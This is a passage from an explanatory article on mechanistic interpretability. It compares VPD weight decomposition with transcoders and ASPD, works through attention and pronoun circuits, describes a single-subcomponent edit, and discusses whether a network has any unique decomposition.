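Only a few subcomponents are needed at each position, which is evidence that different inputs use different weights. This evidence depends on VPD correctly identifying the unneeded subcomponents. It doesn't show that the subcomponents form modules, because it doesn't measure how strongly they interact. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents but rarely used the groups in their analysis.

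### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. With the usual training methods, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts. This was partly because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while a transcoder is normally trained to match one layer's output.

When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, but only under the conditions used in their training. Each transcoder received either the input that the original model would have supplied or an input that included errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

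| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders trained on inputs with errors had apparently learned to compensate for each other's mistakes, so they no longer faithfully copied the layers they replaced. VPD's subcomponents are less able to do this because they are pieces of the original weights.

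VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use, counted slightly differently here, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used most of their dictionary whatever its size.

The researchers measured interpretability by giving a language model several passages where a subcomponent mattered and one where it didn't, then testing whether the model could pick out the one where it didn't. VPD's subcomponents did about as well on this test as features from ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable, because ignoring those values barely affected the loss.

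### Attention across several heads

VPD can also decompose attention, which transcoders leave intact. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from an earlier one, and their product determines how much attention the earlier token gets. If the query is q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, the product is

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂.

Each attention score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs.

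One pair of subcomponents, a query and a key that each have weights in several heads, directs attention to the last few tokens. The model needs the query subcomponent at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. Someone who studied one head at a time might have found a "previous-token head" and missed that other heads shared the mechanism.

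Another pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", which helps the model recognise phrases like "it is likely". The pair often also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

### The princess and her crown

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction under random and adversarial ablation of the others, and found 150. They then traced the two strongest paths to "her":

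- Feed-forward subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess" and pass on the information that she is female. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes it there changes the model's top prediction to "his".
- Other subcomponents detect that "lost" is a verb, and the third layer then makes pronouns more likely.

One subcomponent in the first path responds to female names and words about women, but also to other text, some of it scientific. VPD therefore doesn't always separate unrelated functions.

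Without adversarial ablation, the search found just six subcomponents, which closely matched these two paths. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when the other subcomponents were adversarially ablated, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the parts that keep the rest of the network from producing something else. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same problem.

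The same search on "The prince lost his crown" also found six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it treats male pronouns as the default.

Even the larger set is not a full explanation. The researchers did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents, and their graph shows how strongly one influences another on this sentence, but not the calculation that connects them.

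### Editing one subcomponent

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so a person can change its effect without changing when it activates. The researchers chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

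They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method for training a small change to a model's weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers also say they picked a task that suited VPD. The experiment shows that their description of the subcomponent was accurate enough to guide an edit, but not that VPD is a better way to edit models in general.

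### Larger models

All these results come from one small model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the judge found the intruder 20% of the time with VPD, no better than chance, and 62% of the time with ASPD, the researchers' own method.

ASPD links each weight component to one feature of the model's activations, so that both are active at the same positions. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's output, which makes training easier in deep networks.

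The comparison suggests that VPD may not scale well, although VPD needs careful tuning for each model and its competitors ran the test. ASPD also drops two of the four requirements. Its training doesn't make the components add up to the original weights, and it doesn't test whether unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Its components could therefore be readable without matching mechanisms in the original network.

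### Whether there is one right decomposition

Cao and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which is right. In the greenhouse example, splitting the matrix by reading works best if only one reading is above zero at a time. But if the inputs were always pairs such as (3, 3) or (3, −3), one neuron would output zero for each pair, so a split by neuron would need only one component at a time, while a split by reading would need both. If the inputs could be any pair of numbers, both splits would usually need two components, and the four requirements would give no reason to prefer either.

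Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation of how the networks computed a simple logical function. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict and control a network.

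Some of this ambiguity comes from lenient tests. The six subcomponents that predict "her" also reproduce the model's behaviour, but adversarial ablation shows that they don't fully explain it. Stricter tests can rule out many candidates and still leave more than one.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD five times from different random starting points. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and averaged the similarities, which range from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones.

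| What they compared | Similarity between runs | Similarity before training |
|---|---|---|
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The runs agreed much more than chance would predict, but most subcomponents had no close match in another run. Transcoders trained on the final output also varied a lot between runs, with consistency scores of 0.35 and 0.44 for two types. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, scoring 0.61 and 0.81.

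VPD's scores may be low because training stops at different imperfect solutions, or because several solutions are equally good. The researchers suggest that a network may have "an entire space" of equally valid decompositions, and they question whether real networks have true mechanisms at all. APD and SPD succeeded on test networks with known mechanisms, so their results can't settle this.

How much it matters that a decomposition is unique depends on the claim. An edit that works is useful even if a different decomposition would have led to another edit that works. But a claim that a model has one mechanism for a behaviour, and that removing it removes the behaviour, should also hold for decompositions from other runs.

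### When a network counts as decomposable

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define what it means for a classifier to be decomposable, independently of any particular method. They consider splitting it into smaller networks that each score some of the classes, with a rule for combining the scores. The split has to meet two conditions:

- **Same decisions:** the combined parts may disagree with the original on at most a small share, ε, of inputs within a distance τ of the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can change the answer.
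- **Different parts:** the overlap between any two parts must stay below a limit, γ, and each part must be smaller than the original by a margin that depends on a fourth setting, η.

Neither condition is enough by itself, because identical copies of the network would meet the first and arbitrary fragments could meet the second. The definition focuses on the boundary because overall accuracy can hide important changes. If 20 of 1,000 test images are near the boundary, a split could change the answer on all 20 and still agree with the original on 98% of the images.

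Lee and colleagues found that language transformers mostly kept the same decisions near the boundary, while image models often did not. They suggest that many visual tasks may be inherently hard to decompose. But their program finds the parts by pruning with learned masks, so a failure could also mean that it missed a good split. A success shows that smaller networks can reproduce the decisions, but the original network may not make them in separate parts.

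The result also depends on the four limits, which the researcher has to choose. A network might count as decomposable if the parts may disagree with it on up to 5% of borderline inputs, but not if the limit is 1%. VPD requires a similar choice about how many steps of adversarial search to run, because the same decomposition can withstand 20 steps fairly well and fail completely after 160.
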